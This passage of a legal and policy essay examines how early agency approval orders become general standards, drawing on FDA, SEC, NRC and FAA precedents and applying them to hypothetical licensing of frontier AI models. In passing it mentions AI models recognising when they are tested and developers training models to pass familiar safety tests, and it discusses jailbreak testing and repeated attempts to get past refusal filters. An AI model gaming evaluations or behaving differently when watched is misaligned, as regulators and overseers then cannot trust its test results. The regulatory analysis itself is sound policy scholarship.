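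Smith's use of the numbers is less convincing. He thought it implausible that more than a million denial orders could rest on similar facts. But 1.2 million was the number of products, and the first wave of denials went to 320 applicants, who could easily all have lacked the same kind of expensive study. Smith also calculated that the FDA had approved fewer than one in 100,000 flavoured products, and inferred that it had in effect banned them. But most of the products he counted came from makers who never submitted the evidence. The ten approvals suggest that the FDA imposed a demanding requirement rather than a ban, although such a requirement can still be a rule.

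Smith then found that none of the three situations Justice Murphy described in *Chenery II* applied. The risk to young people was foreseeable, the FDA had plenty of experience, and it evidently thought one standard could cover every flavour. He conceded that the agency might have lacked experience when it decided its first case. On this view, an agency may develop a standard through orders while it is unsure, but it needs a rule once it is confident. Congress could reasonably adopt that policy, but it is harder to find in *Chenery II*, because Murphy left the choice of procedure mainly to the agency. The Fifth Circuit also adopted the two tests from *Brown-Forman*, which have the same weakness.

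In the second half of the opinion, Smith held that even if an agency may make a standard like this by adjudication, it must use formal adjudication, in which the parties get a hearing and the agency decides based on the hearing record. This could affect many more agencies than the first half, because most licensing is informal, with no hearing. Smith thought it would be senseless to require public comment for a rule and then let an agency impose the same obligation with neither comment nor a hearing. He noted that in *Bell Aerospace* the buyers and the company had received a full hearing.

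Smith's argument has some force, since NicQuid had less opportunity to contest the FDA's requirement than Bell Aerospace had to contest the Board's. But Alito was describing informal adjudication when he wrote that the FDA could work out its standard while evaluating applications, and Smith did not reconcile his view with that remark. Smith also relied on *United States v. Mead* (2001), which concerned when judges should defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute, not how an agency must make policy. A formal hearing for one applicant would not let its competitors or the public take part either.

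Smith considered himself bound by a 2023 ruling in which his court had provisionally sided with another e-cigarette company. Huie thought that ruling was "difficult to square" with the Supreme Court's later decision. Huie has the better argument on the law as it stands, mainly because of Alito's remark. Smith's criticism is sound on fairness to applicants, because the FDA could, without writing a rule, have told companies about the missing evidence and given them time to produce it.

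The companies cannot yet sell their products. Keller and Heckman, the law firm that represented the companies, explains in *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* that the court did not reject the comparison requirement on its merits. The FDA may reconsider the requirement, adopt it through notice and comment or find another lawful procedure. Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) assumed that the agency would seek further review.

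The result may depend on where a company sues. The statute lets it sue in Washington, D.C., or in its home circuit. NicQuid was based outside the Fifth Circuit but was able to sue there by filing jointly with a Texas retailer. Other manufacturers can probably do the same.

### Medical devices: an order that creates a class

The FDA's De Novo route for medical devices does openly what the e-cigarette companies accused the agency of doing covertly. US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. A new device that resembles nothing on the market automatically falls into the highest class, which has the most demanding approval process. Since 1997, companies have been able to ask the FDA to put a novel device of low or moderate risk into a lower class. If the FDA agrees, its order creates a new category for that type of device. For a moderate-risk device, the order also lists requirements, called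 "special controls", that every later device in the category must meet.

In April 2018 the FDA granted such a request for IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It tells a primary care doctor whether to refer the patient, without a specialist looking at the image. The company had tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics, where it correctly detected significant disease about 87% of the time and correctly ruled it out about 90% of the time. The special controls set no minimum accuracy, but they require later makers of such software to report its accuracy in clinical tests, train the people who use it, and have a protocol for judging which changes could affect safety.

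A second company, Eyenuk, obtained clearance for similar software in 2020 by comparing it with IDx-DR. A later applicant must normally show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, which includes being as safe and effective as the earlier one. The first company's test results can therefore become a practical benchmark even though the special controls do not include them.

Only the first applicant has a right to be heard before the FDA makes a De Novo order. Afterwards, the agency announces the new category in the Federal Register and publishes a summary of its reasons. The category's controls bind competitors much as a rule would, because the FDA adds the category to its regulations. Competitors can argue that their product belongs in a different category, but they cannot ignore a control they think is unnecessary.

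A court would have little reason to call a De Novo order a disguised rule, because Congress expressly gave it this effect. But Congress made the first classification easier to create than to change. To move a type of device to another class because of new information, the FDA generally has to publish a proposal, convene an expert panel and consider public comments. Outsiders therefore get their best chance to comment after companies have designed products around the first order.

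### Exchange-traded funds: orders first, a rule much later

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a collection of investments. Its investors usually trade shares with one another on a stock exchange at the market price, and only large institutions exchange shares with the fund itself, in big blocks. Congress wrote the Investment Company Act of 1940 with ordinary mutual funds in mind. Investors in those funds can return their shares to the fund for their portion of its assets. An ETF could not operate without exemptions from several parts of the Act. The SEC may grant these exemptions by rule or by order if they are in the public interest and consistent with protecting investors.

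The SEC began granting exemptions for exchange-traded funds by order in the early 1990s. The best-known early fund, which tracks the S&P 500 index, started trading in January 1993. Each new sponsor then had to file its own application. Lawyers copied the representations and conditions in earlier orders because the SEC's staff had already accepted them. By 2019 the SEC had issued more than 300 orders.

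Outsiders had slightly more opportunity to take part here than under the De Novo route. The SEC published a notice of each application before granting it, and anyone interested could ask for a hearing. But a notice about one company's fund was easy to miss, and a rival had little reason to object to an exemption it hoped to copy. Small investors were unlikely to realize that the conditions in one order might later apply to their own savings.

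The orders did not bind later applicants as a rule would, and their terms changed over time. Some older sponsors had more freedom than newer ones to choose which securities they exchanged with large institutions. Two companies could therefore run nearly identical funds under different conditions, depending on when they had applied. An agency that learns from experience will produce some such differences, but they become unfair if the early companies keep an advantage for years after the agency has changed its mind.

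The SEC proposed a general rule for ETFs in 2008 but did not adopt it. It proposed a new version in 2018 and adopted the rule in September 2019, after notice and comment. Most ETFs can now operate without an individual order if they meet the rule's conditions. The SEC also withdrew many older orders after a transition period, so that competing funds would follow the same terms.

The SEC's orders on exchange-traded funds are probably the best example of orders leading to a good rule. By 2019 the SEC knew which conditions worked, and it could ask for comments on a real industry instead of a hypothetical one. But the industry already held more than $3 trillion, so while commenters could still influence the details, it was much too late to ask whether the SEC should have allowed these funds. A regulator that wants public views on the basic level of acceptable risk in AI could not wait 27 years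 to ask for them.

### Reactor designs: public comment before approval

In 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created a way to approve a standard reactor design separately from any power station. It certifies the design by rule, so the public can comment before the approval becomes final. A utility that later applies to build the reactor can rely on the certification instead of proving the design safe again. Local opponents can still object to matters such as the site, but they generally cannot reopen questions that the NRC settled in the rule.

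NuScale, an American company, applied at the end of 2016 to certify a small reactor that would produce about 50 megawatts of electricity. The NRC's staff finished their technical review in August 2020. The agency proposed a rule certifying the design in July 2021, took comments and issued the final version in January 2023. The rule expressly left three questions unresolved, including whether the tubes in the steam generator would stay intact under certain unstable flows of water. Any company applying to build the reactor would have to answer those questions itself.

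AI approvals would benefit from a similarly clear statement of what the regulator has not decided, because that would make it harder for a later applicant, or the regulator's own staff, to treat a gap in the first approval as permission. The certification settles questions about NuScale's reactor but does not bind other manufacturers, which can propose entirely different designs.

Making a rule delayed the approval. The final rule came more than two years after the technical review ended, and by then NuScale had developed a 77-megawatt version. For that version, it sought a different kind of approval, which the NRC's staff can give without making a rule. The staff approved it in May 2025, less than two and a half years after the company applied. This approval is less secure, because it does not bind the commissioners or the judges who hear licensing disputes. Companies can thus choose between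 a slower approval that settles more and a faster one that settles less, which seems fairer to outsiders than a fast approval that settles everything.

### Aircraft: special conditions for novel features

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has detailed safety rules for aircraft. When those rules are inadequate for a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for that aircraft, which must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. The FAA treats special conditions as rules, although each set covers only one design.

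The FAA does not think the APA requires it to take comments on a rule for a single design, but its own regulations normally require it to do so. The manufacturer, its competitors, pilots and passengers can all comment on the proposed text. The agency may skip this step if waiting would significantly delay aircraft deliveries, in which case it invites comments when it publishes the final conditions. It may also skip the step if people have already had a chance to comment on nearly identical conditions for another aircraft.

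Special conditions legally bind only the design for which the FAA wrote them, but the agency reuses the wording when another manufacturer adopts the same feature, as it has done many times with lithium batteries. Because the FAA can skip advance comment on conditions nearly identical to earlier ones, the first proposal may be the only one on which outsiders can comment in advance. Anyone who ignores that proposal because it concerns another company's aircraft may miss the best chance to influence the standard.

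Public comments do not always change the conditions the FAA sets, as Boeing's 787 shows. In 2007 the FAA proposed special conditions for the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries, which can overheat and burn in ways that older types do not. A pilots' union asked the agency to require a way for the crew to put out a battery fire. The FAA issued nine conditions that October without adding this requirement. In January 2013 a battery caught fire on a 787 parked in Boston and another failed during a flight in Japan, and the FAA grounded the US 787 fleet.

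US accident investigators later found that Boeing had underestimated how badly a short circuit inside one cell could affect the rest of the battery, and that the FAA had not caught the mistake. The pilots had been able to comment on the conditions, but not on the tests and assumptions Boeing later used to show compliance. A safety case for an AI model would contain similar tests and assumptions, and many of them would probably be confidential.

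## How the first safety case approvals would become general standards

Suppose Congress forbids developers to release a frontier model until a regulator finds "reasonable assurance" that the model will not cause catastrophic harm. The statute does not define that phrase, and the regulator has not yet made a rule about it. Two developers, A and B, apply for approval a few months apart.

Developer A plans to offer its model through a website. The main worry is that someone will use the model to help make a biological weapon, so the developer has trained it to refuse such requests and added filters that block dangerous answers. The developer hires a testing firm, whose specialists try 200 times to get past these safeguards and succeed twice.

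### What two failures in 200 show

The safeguards failed in 1% of the tests, but A may have been lucky. Statisticians therefore calculate how high the true failure rate could be before a result this good became implausible, which by convention usually means it had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

If the true rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of two or fewer failures in 200 tests is:

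(1 − *p*)^200 + 200*p*(1 − *p*)^199 + 19,900*p*²(1 − *p*)^198

The three terms are the chances of no failures, one failure and two failures. (There are 19,900 ways to pick two tests out of 200.) The total equals 5% when *p* is about 3.1%. At that rate, the three chances are roughly 0.2%, 1.2% and 3.7%. A can therefore say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3.1%. This bound is one-sided because it limits only how high the rate could be.

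The calculation is only as reliable as the tests. The regulator would learn little more from two hundred versions of the same trick than from one. The model may also behave better in tests than in use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested.

Attackers can exploit even a 3% failure rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A's safety case therefore relies heavily on monitoring. Software flags suspicious requests, and staff close an account after a few of them.

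The regulator approves the model on condition that A keeps up the monitoring and reports serious incidents. In its published reasons, the regulator states that a failure rate "below about 3%", together with the monitoring, provides reasonable assurance.

### The second applicant

Developer B's testers succeed in 5 of 200 attempts, a measured rate of 2.5%. The same calculation gives an upper bound of about 5.2%.

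In A's order, the regulator decided that about 3% was good enough given A's monitoring, but not that 5% was too high, so it could approve B without contradicting itself. If it refuses B because of the higher figure, something close to A's result becomes a requirement. If it approves B, the next applicant with a bound of 5% will cite that decision. The second order may therefore do more than the first to set the limit, although the first has already led everyone to discuss safety in terms of failures per 200 tests.

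The regulator would have only weak evidence that B's model is more dangerous. If two equally safe models produced seven failures between them, A's would account for two or fewer about 22% of the time by chance. The regulator could still reasonably refuse B approval, because the statute requires developers to show that their models are safe and B has shown less than A. But it should say that it refused because B's evidence is too thin, not because B's model is worse.

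The outcome also depends on whether the regulator applies "below about 3%" to the measured rate or to the 95% bound, which allows for error. Both developers pass if it applies to the measured rate. If it applies to the bound, B fails, and A passes only because of the word "about". An official drafting the first order might not notice the ambiguity, since A's application succeeds on either reading.

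If the bound is what matters, B can try to lower it by running more tests. But if B keeps failing 2.5% of them, it will need more than 2,000 tests to match A's bound. B could run fewer tests by repeating the set of 200 and hoping for a better result. With a true failure rate of 2.5%, it has about a 12% chance of two or fewer failures each time, and nearly an even chance of doing so at least once in five tries. The first order should therefore require developers to report every run, though nobody may think to include that condition if A ran its tests only once.

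A's order also favours the kind of tests A ran, even for models that pose different dangers. A tested conversations about biological weapons because that was the main danger from its model. Suppose B's model is better at breaking into computer networks. B could design tests for that danger, but the regulator's staff could more easily compare the two developers if B repeated A's tests. B may well do so to please the staff, and spend less on the tests that matter more for its own model.

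The regulator has also accepted a testing firm that A chose and paid. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still depend entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. If the regulator wants government testers to examine B's model, B will ask why A could use a private firm. The regulator can answer that it has since found weaknesses in that arrangement, but its duty to be consistent requires it to explain this in its decision.

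Monitoring gives B its best chance to distinguish its case from A's. If B checks customers' identities and closes an account after one suspicious request, an attacker gets fewer attempts, so a failure rate of 5% may be no more dangerous than A's 3%. If B instead plans to let customers run the model on their own computers, it cannot watch for repeated attempts, and even 3% would be too high. The danger of a given failure rate depends on the monitoring, but a busy official can copy the number more easily than the reasoning behind it.

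### Differences from labor law

The Labor Board decides hundreds of cases a year, so employers can learn fairly quickly how far a new standard extends. An AI regulator would decide far fewer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. Each decision would matter more, and months might pass before another application revealed a mistake in the first decision.

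Having so few applicants also helps, because the regulator knows which companies its first order will affect and could ask for their views before approving A. The regulator would need to read their answers carefully, because a rival gains if A's release is delayed but also gains from a lenient standard that it can use later.

The public would see less of the evidence than it usually does in a labor case. In *Brown-Forman*, anyone can read about the raise, the bottles of bourbon and the managers' emails. An AI regulator could not safely publish the two prompts that defeated A's safeguards, and A would probably claim that much of the rest was a trade secret. B would learn that A had failed twice in 200 tests but not how hard the testers had tried. If B used better testers, its safeguards might be stronger than A's despite its five failures, but B could not show this by comparing the two sets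 of tests. The regulator could help by publishing the testers' qualifications, the hours they spent on each attempt and how much they knew about the filters.

In *Cemex*, two opposing sides fought over the new standard, but nobody has the job of arguing against A's application. An AI regulator's staff may question A closely, but they cannot appeal if their superiors approve the model. A developer can challenge a refusal in court but has no reason to challenge its own approval. Unless the statute lets outsiders challenge approvals, judges will mostly hear complaints that the regulator has been too strict rather than too lenient.

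Models also change much faster than jobs. A buyer at an aircraft plant does much the same work from one year to the next, but A may replace its model before the regulator has finished reviewing B's. The order's reasoning will remain in use after the model is replaced. Suppose A's next model can help with a project for several days instead of answering one question at a time. The same 3% failure rate in short conversations would then be a much weaker measure of the danger.

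Because AI models are replaced quickly, A will soon need another approval, which gives the regulator frequent chances to correct itself. Whether it uses them depends partly on its resources. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an approval requirement is effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. A regulator that falls behind will be tempted to approve whatever resembles A's first application.

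### Why there is no settled figure to use

The safety cases and risk reports that developers already produce do not share a common measure, so a regulator would have trouble borrowing a threshold from them instead of inventing one. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, says that AI has no "common measuring stick" comparable to the hazard categories for nuclear facilities, and no agreed safeguards for each level of risk.

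Developers have often had to state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's danger threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice that kind of help. Later in 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might itself cause a catastrophe by acting against people's interests. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

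These were sensible ways to act under uncertainty, but they leave open what a regulator would count as "reasonable assurance". Must a developer show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, or is it enough to add safeguards as if the ability were there? If a company says that a risk is very low, how low does it have to be? The regulator would have to answer such questions in its first order, even if only by accepting what A had done.

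A numerical limit, such as the one-in-ten-million annual chance of a mass-casualty event in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, would not remove the problem. Suppose ten people a year each make one serious attempt to get help from A's model, and 3% of attempts succeed. Attackers would then get past the safeguards an average of 0.3 times a year. The annual risk would stay below the limit only if each success had less than about a one-in-three-million chance of leading to such an event.

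No set of 200 tests can establish that last figure, because it depends on whether attackers can obtain materials, whether they make mistakes, whether the police stop them and how much the model's help matters. The regulator would have to rely largely on expert judgment, perhaps from specialists A had chosen. The failure rate is the easiest part of the safety case to measure and copy, but most of the assurance in this example has to come from other parts of the case.

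### The case against early orders

Early orders may give the first developer's methods an advantage that has little to do with their quality. That developer designed its tests around its own product and the tools it already had. Once the regulator accepts them, testing firms will offer the same tests to other developers, and the regulator's staff will learn to interpret the results. A developer that could show safety in another way, for instance by examining the computations inside its model, would have to persuade officials without an earlier approval to cite.

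The tests may also become less useful as more developers adopt them, because developers can train their models to pass familiar tests without making the models safer against unfamiliar attacks. The regulator can reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret and changing them often, but applicants then have more difficulty knowing what they must achieve.

The public also has an interest in who sets the standard. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations urged that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). An order approving A's safety case would formally meet that demand, because a public official would sign it. But if A had proposed the tests, the failure rate and the monitoring, the government would mainly have agreed to a company's standard.

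*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes instead that federal science, security and health agencies define levels of hazard and the safeguards each requires, test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. This would help applicants and make it harder for A to define the standard alone. But six months is very little time, and the nuclear and laboratory safety categories that inspired the proposal cover materials and germs that scientists understand far better than the next frontier model. The agencies could probably publish useful categories by then, but the detailed safeguards might be little more than a collection of current industry practices.

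### The case for early orders

The regulator has to give A an answer, as the SEC had to give Chenery one. Delaying that answer until a complete set of rules is ready would in effect ban new models in the meantime. People who want AI development to slow down may welcome that, but any ban should come from an open decision by Congress, not from an agency's delay. If the regulator approves A without explaining why, B will know even less about what it has to show, and courts will have little to review.

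The regulator could also rush out a rule fixing the limit at 3% in 200 tests. This would be more open than an order and would bind everyone equally. But unless the rule allowed exceptions, B could no longer argue that its better monitoring made a 5% rate acceptable. If researchers then found that the tests missed an important kind of attack, the regulator would normally need another rulemaking to replace them. If it had instead relied on A's order, it could ask B for better tests and explain why.

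Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, made a similar point about speed in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He said that trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He proposes a competitive market of independent verifiers, though someone would still have to decide what the verifiers should accept. Even so, his warning, like Murphy's reasoning in *Chenery II*, supports deciding the first few cases before fixing the details in a rule.

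Early orders are therefore probably the better choice for the first few models, provided the regulator treats them as provisional. It could give A's approval an expiry date, state which questions it has left open, as the NRC did with NuScale's reactor, and say that other kinds of evidence may be equally good. It could also publish a redacted version of A's safety case and take comments for a few weeks before deciding, which would not be a great burden with so few applicants.

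The justification for deciding case by case weakens with each application the regulator decides the same way. When it approves A, it can truthfully say that it is still learning. If it then holds B and a third developer to the 3% figure without reconsidering the arguments, it has stopped learning and is applying a general standard. With about five developers replacing their models every few months, it could reach that point within a year. The SEC could let its exemptions for exchange-traded funds accumulate for decades, partly because a badly designed fund mainly threatens its own investors. An AI regulator should start work on a rule soon after its first approval, so that it has a proposal ready once it has enough experience.

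### What the pending bills would require

Hashim and colleagues report that three federal bills would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block the release of dangerous frontier models, but only the MONITOR Act would require approval for every advanced model.

| Bill | Approval before release? | Safety standards | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
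| MONITOR Act | Yes | Independent organisations would verify models | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | No general licence, but the government could block a release | The government would set binding standards and test models itself | Discussion draft |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No general licence, but the government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards | Representative Lori Trahan released the revision in November |

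The date for the MONITOR Act comes from Schiff's news release, carried by Targeted News Service. The bill comes closest to the example of A and B because it would require approval. The regulator's first decisions would be orders that later applicants could cite. Hashim and colleagues do not mention any requirement to finish a rule before the first approval. If the final law does not address this, the regulator will probably be free to start with orders, within the limits courts have set.

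The SAFE AI Act would create fewer precedents of this kind. A developer would have to meet the government's standards, but the Commerce Secretary would not necessarily issue a reasoned decision each time a model passed. If the Secretary let A release its model without giving reasons, B would not know why the model had passed. The first detailed reasons might come from a decision to block a model, from which developers would learn what was too dangerous but not what was safe enough.

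Beyond decisions about individual releases, the draft would also let CAISI require developers to specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep to those limits. As with A's tests, the first limit CAISI accepted from one developer would give the others a figure to copy.

The reference to government-set standards suggests that some standards would come before the first decisions, but it does not specify how they would be made. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, while the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once. Even the Labor Board's hospital rule took slightly longer than 18 months. A new AI regulator might finish a short rule in that time, but the rule could easily repeat terms like "acceptable risk" and leave the details to individual cases.

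The sponsors have not finished the text. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Don Beyer said that they were still seeking advice from experts. His Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use. This resembles a safety case, but it does not specify who would decide whether a developer had done enough.

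The FRONTIER Act relies more on developers' own plans. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version would have required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that met the bill's minimum requirements and drew on "widely-accepted" national, international and industry methods. An independent auditor would have checked each year whether developers had complied, and the public would have seen a redacted report.

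A general standard could develop under that system even without an approval order. If auditors accepted A's 200 tests and other developers copied them, the tests would become widely accepted, and B would have a reason to include them in its framework. The public would have no more opportunity to comment than in an approval case, and courts might have no government decision to review. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revision adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, as a category of catastrophic risk. Developers have even less agreed practice to draw on for that risk.

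None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. A state could therefore demand more than the federal regulator had accepted from A, and B might have to meet the stricter standard to sell its model there. An earlier draft, released in June by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

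Congress could forbid approvals until the regulator has made a rule, or it could expressly allow orders for a fixed period, such as two years, and require a rule after that. The second option would suit an immature science better, because it would let the regulator learn from A and B but not let it postpone public comment indefinitely. Congress would also have to specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline, since agencies often do.

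None of this is likely to become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, including the original FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed as pending in a House committee in September. The sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, and could then specify whether the first approvals may come before the first rule.

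## Which approval orders a court would reject

Small changes in the wording of A's approval could determine what a court later lets the regulator do. The table lists the predicted result for six versions. In the first five, Congress has required approval before release and let the regulator choose between orders and rules. No court has reviewed such an approval, so the predictions are based on cases about other agencies.

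| What the regulator does | What a court would probably do | How sure the prediction is |
|---|---|---|
| Approves A on its own facts | Uphold the approval | Very |
| Adds that every later applicant must meet A's bound | Uphold the approval, but let B dispute the bound | Moderately, since appeals courts differ |
| Sets a stricter bound for later applicants only | Uphold the approval, but give the stricter bound no force of its own | Fairly |
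| Refuses B under a standard found only in A's unpublished order | Set the refusal aside | Very, if the refusal cites that order |
| Withdraws approval from models already on sale | Weigh the danger against the developers' reliance | Not very |
| Sets the standard by order although the statute requires a regulation | Reject the standard | Very |

### An approval on its own facts

If the regulator finds that A's test results and monitoring together give reasonable assurance, and announces nothing more, a court would almost certainly uphold the order. *Chenery II* and Justice Alito's remark about the FDA in the e-cigarette case, *Wages and White Lion*, both support letting an agency decide an application before it has a detailed rule.

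The order would not become a rule just because every other developer will study it. In his Sixth Circuit dissent in *Brown-Forman*, Judge Mathis cited *ITServe Alliance*, a 2023 case in which the D.C. Circuit gave "little weight" to the number of future cases an agency's action will govern when deciding whether the action was a rule or an order. The order would also pass the *Brown-Forman* majority's two tests, because the regulator would draw its conclusion from A's evidence and would need that conclusion to answer A.

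A court could still reject the approval for more ordinary reasons. If the 200 tests were all versions of one trick, a judge might find they were not substantial evidence. There is also a small risk that other courts will follow the Fifth Circuit's *NicQuid* decision and require a formal hearing before an agency makes policy in a licensing case.

### A bound for every later applicant

Now suppose the regulator adds a sentence requiring every later applicant to show an upper bound no higher than A's 3.1%. A court would probably not examine that sentence until the regulator used it to refuse B, whose bound is 5.2%.

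Much would then depend on how the regulator had reasoned in A's case. If it approved A because 3.1% was low enough, the bound helped decide the application, and B would have difficulty calling it a disguised rule. If it found that A's monitoring was enough by itself and then announced the bound for everyone's benefit, it did something close to what the Labor Board did in *Cemex*, where the old standard had already settled the outcome. The Sixth Circuit held that the *Cemex* standard had no value as precedent, and the Fifth Circuit has adopted the same tests. The Ninth Circuit would probably be more tolerant, judging by its decision for the FDA in *Drip More*.

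The regulator can avoid most of this uncertainty when it decides B's application. If it defends the bound again and explains why B's monitoring does not make up for the higher figure, its refusal would probably survive even in the Sixth Circuit, where Judge McKeague complained that the Board had only cited *Cemex*. If it only cites A's order, the refusal is at risk even in courts more favorable to agencies, because an agency that will not hear arguments against a precedent is treating it as a rule. The extra sentence is therefore of little safe use to the regulator.

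Rounding the limit from 3.1% down to 3% would also be a mistake, because A would then exceed it, and the regulator would have announced a standard that it did not apply to the only party in the case.

### A stricter bound for later applicants only

The regulator might do the same deliberately. Suppose it thinks 3% is too loose for the next generation of models, so it approves A and announces that later applicants must show a bound of 1%.

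The agency would have a good reason to exempt A from the new limit. Even if A's safeguards had stopped all 200 attacks, its upper bound would have been about 1.5%, still above the new limit. A would have needed 299 tests without a failure, and nobody had told it to run that many. But the Labor Board also had a good reason to exempt the employers in *Excelsior*, and six justices in *Wyman-Gordon* still condemned the standard the Board announced there.

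A court would probably hold that the 1% bound is not legally binding on its own. Even defenders of policymaking by order tend to object to this use of it. Mathis gave *Excelsior* as his example of a possible abuse, and Shahriari-Parsa would allow a new standard only if the agency applies it in the same case.

Whether a court would reject the order refusing B is less certain. The regulator would point out that the Supreme Court enforced the order against Wyman-Gordon despite the flaw in *Excelsior*. The Sixth Circuit majority answered that argument by treating the flaw as harmless, because the order against Wyman-Gordon had a sufficient justification of its own. On that view, B would lose if the regulator had also explained why a bound of 5.2% does not satisfy the statute, and win if the regulator had relied on the 1% figure alone.

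The regulator has two safer ways to reach the same goal. It could approve A on condition that A meets the 1% bound within six months. The condition would be part of the licence, so the standard would apply to A, and A could challenge the condition if six months were too short. Or the regulator could issue the figure as a statement of policy, which needs no public comment, and remain willing to accept other evidence. But if officials refuse every applicant above 1% without considering its arguments, a court may decide that the policy is a rule.

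### A standard in an unpublished order

The regulator might keep A's order confidential because the order describes successful attacks, then refuse to approve B for exceeding the level it accepted in A's case. Unless B had timely notice of the order's terms, the Freedom of Information Act's limit on relying on unpublished precedents would apply, and a court would very probably set the refusal aside.

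The regulator could prevent the problem by sending B a redacted copy before B designed its tests. A copy sent with the refusal would be too late to help. The need to keep the attacks secret would not justify keeping the bound secret, since the regulator can publish a percentage without publishing the prompts that defeated A's safeguards.

State courts have dealt with similar complaints about standards that an agency never formally adopted. In *Salmon Brook Convalescent Home, Inc. v. Commission on Hospitals & Health Care*, a dispute over nursing home rates, a Connecticut trial court found that a state commission had relied on three guidelines, including a "7% gross revenue rule", without adopting them as regulations. The court declared the commission's 1977 decision void and sent the case back. The ruling rested on state law, so a federal judge would give it little weight.

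B's main difficulty would be proving that officials measured it against A. If the regulator writes only that B has not shown reasonable assurance, B may never learn of the comparison. The e-cigarette companies could not prove there was a secret standard even though they had an internal memo.

### Models already on sale

Suppose the regulator adopts the 1% bound in B's case and requires developers in the same order to stop selling any approved model that misses it. A would lose its licence in a proceeding it was not a party to. A court would almost certainly reject that part of the order.

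Under section 558 of the APA, an agency must normally tell a licence holder in writing what is wrong and give it a chance to comply before starting proceedings to withdraw the licence. The section makes exceptions for wilful misconduct and for cases in which public health, interest or safety requires faster action. An AI regulator could often invoke the safety exception, but it would still have to make a decision about A's own model.

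If the regulator does open a case against A, the result is much harder to predict. Judges would weigh something like the five factors from the Dallas strike case. The Sixth Circuit has a shorter test based on reliance on the earlier law, the purpose of the statute and any injustice to the party. Mathis thought the distillery clearly failed this test for lack of reliance. A's position would be almost the opposite, because it built its business on the regulator's written permission.

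The reason for the change would probably matter most. If researchers discover an attack that defeats A's safeguards half the time, a court would be very unlikely to keep the model on the market just because A had relied on its approval. If the regulator has learned nothing new but wants a larger margin of safety, a court might expect the regulator to give A time to adapt. A court would be very unlikely to let the regulator fine A for sales that the approval allowed.

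The regulator can reduce A's reliance in advance by giving the approval an expiry date and reserving the right to tighten its conditions. A developer with a one-year approval cannot plausibly claim that it expected ten years of sales.

### A statute that requires a regulation

Congress can take away the regulator's choice of procedure. The D.C. Circuit (2002) considered a statute that did this in a dispute about vehicle emissions tests. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "shall by regulation establish methods and procedures" for testing new vehicles. In 1999 the EPA adopted a programme called CAP 2000 through a rulemaking, but the rule let each manufacturer develop its own tests instead of specifying them. The EPA would then approve the tests case by case, after private proceedings with that manufacturer.

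Ethyl, which makes fuel and lubricant additives, challenged the programme. In *Ethyl Corp. v. Envtl. Protection Agency*, the court held that the programme was unlawful because the EPA had not established test methods "by regulation".

CAP 2000 closely resembles what the regulator does when it accepts the 200 tests that A designed. If an AI statute contained the same command, a court would very probably reject a standard that came only from A's approval. The words of the statute would be enough for a judge to reach that result without deciding when a precedent becomes a rule or guessing why the regulator had announced it.

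The EPA lost even though it had made a rule. An AI regulator would therefore gain little from a regulation that repeated the phrase "reasonable assurance" and left the tests to private negotiation with each developer. But it would not have to put every detail in the regulation. In 1997 the D.C. Circuit ruled against the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which rated the safety of trucking companies. Congress had told the agency to establish its rating procedure by regulation, and the court later explained that "too much" of the method had appeared in a separate document. An AI regulation might set the bound and the kinds of attack testers must try, and leave the particular prompts to officials.

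The outcome depends largely on what Congress orders the agency to put in a regulation. A statute that requires regulations on how to apply for approval would still let the regulator set the acceptable failure rate by order. The choice between "may" and "shall" also matters, as it did in *Drip More*.

*Ethyl* does not settle what should happen if A applies before the required regulation exists. The regulator could probably refuse approval, since A may not release the model without it. An approval under an improvised standard, even a careful one, would be harder to defend, because Congress had told the regulator to set the standard in public. A sensible statute would include a temporary procedure for the first applicants.

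### How far Brown-Forman carries over

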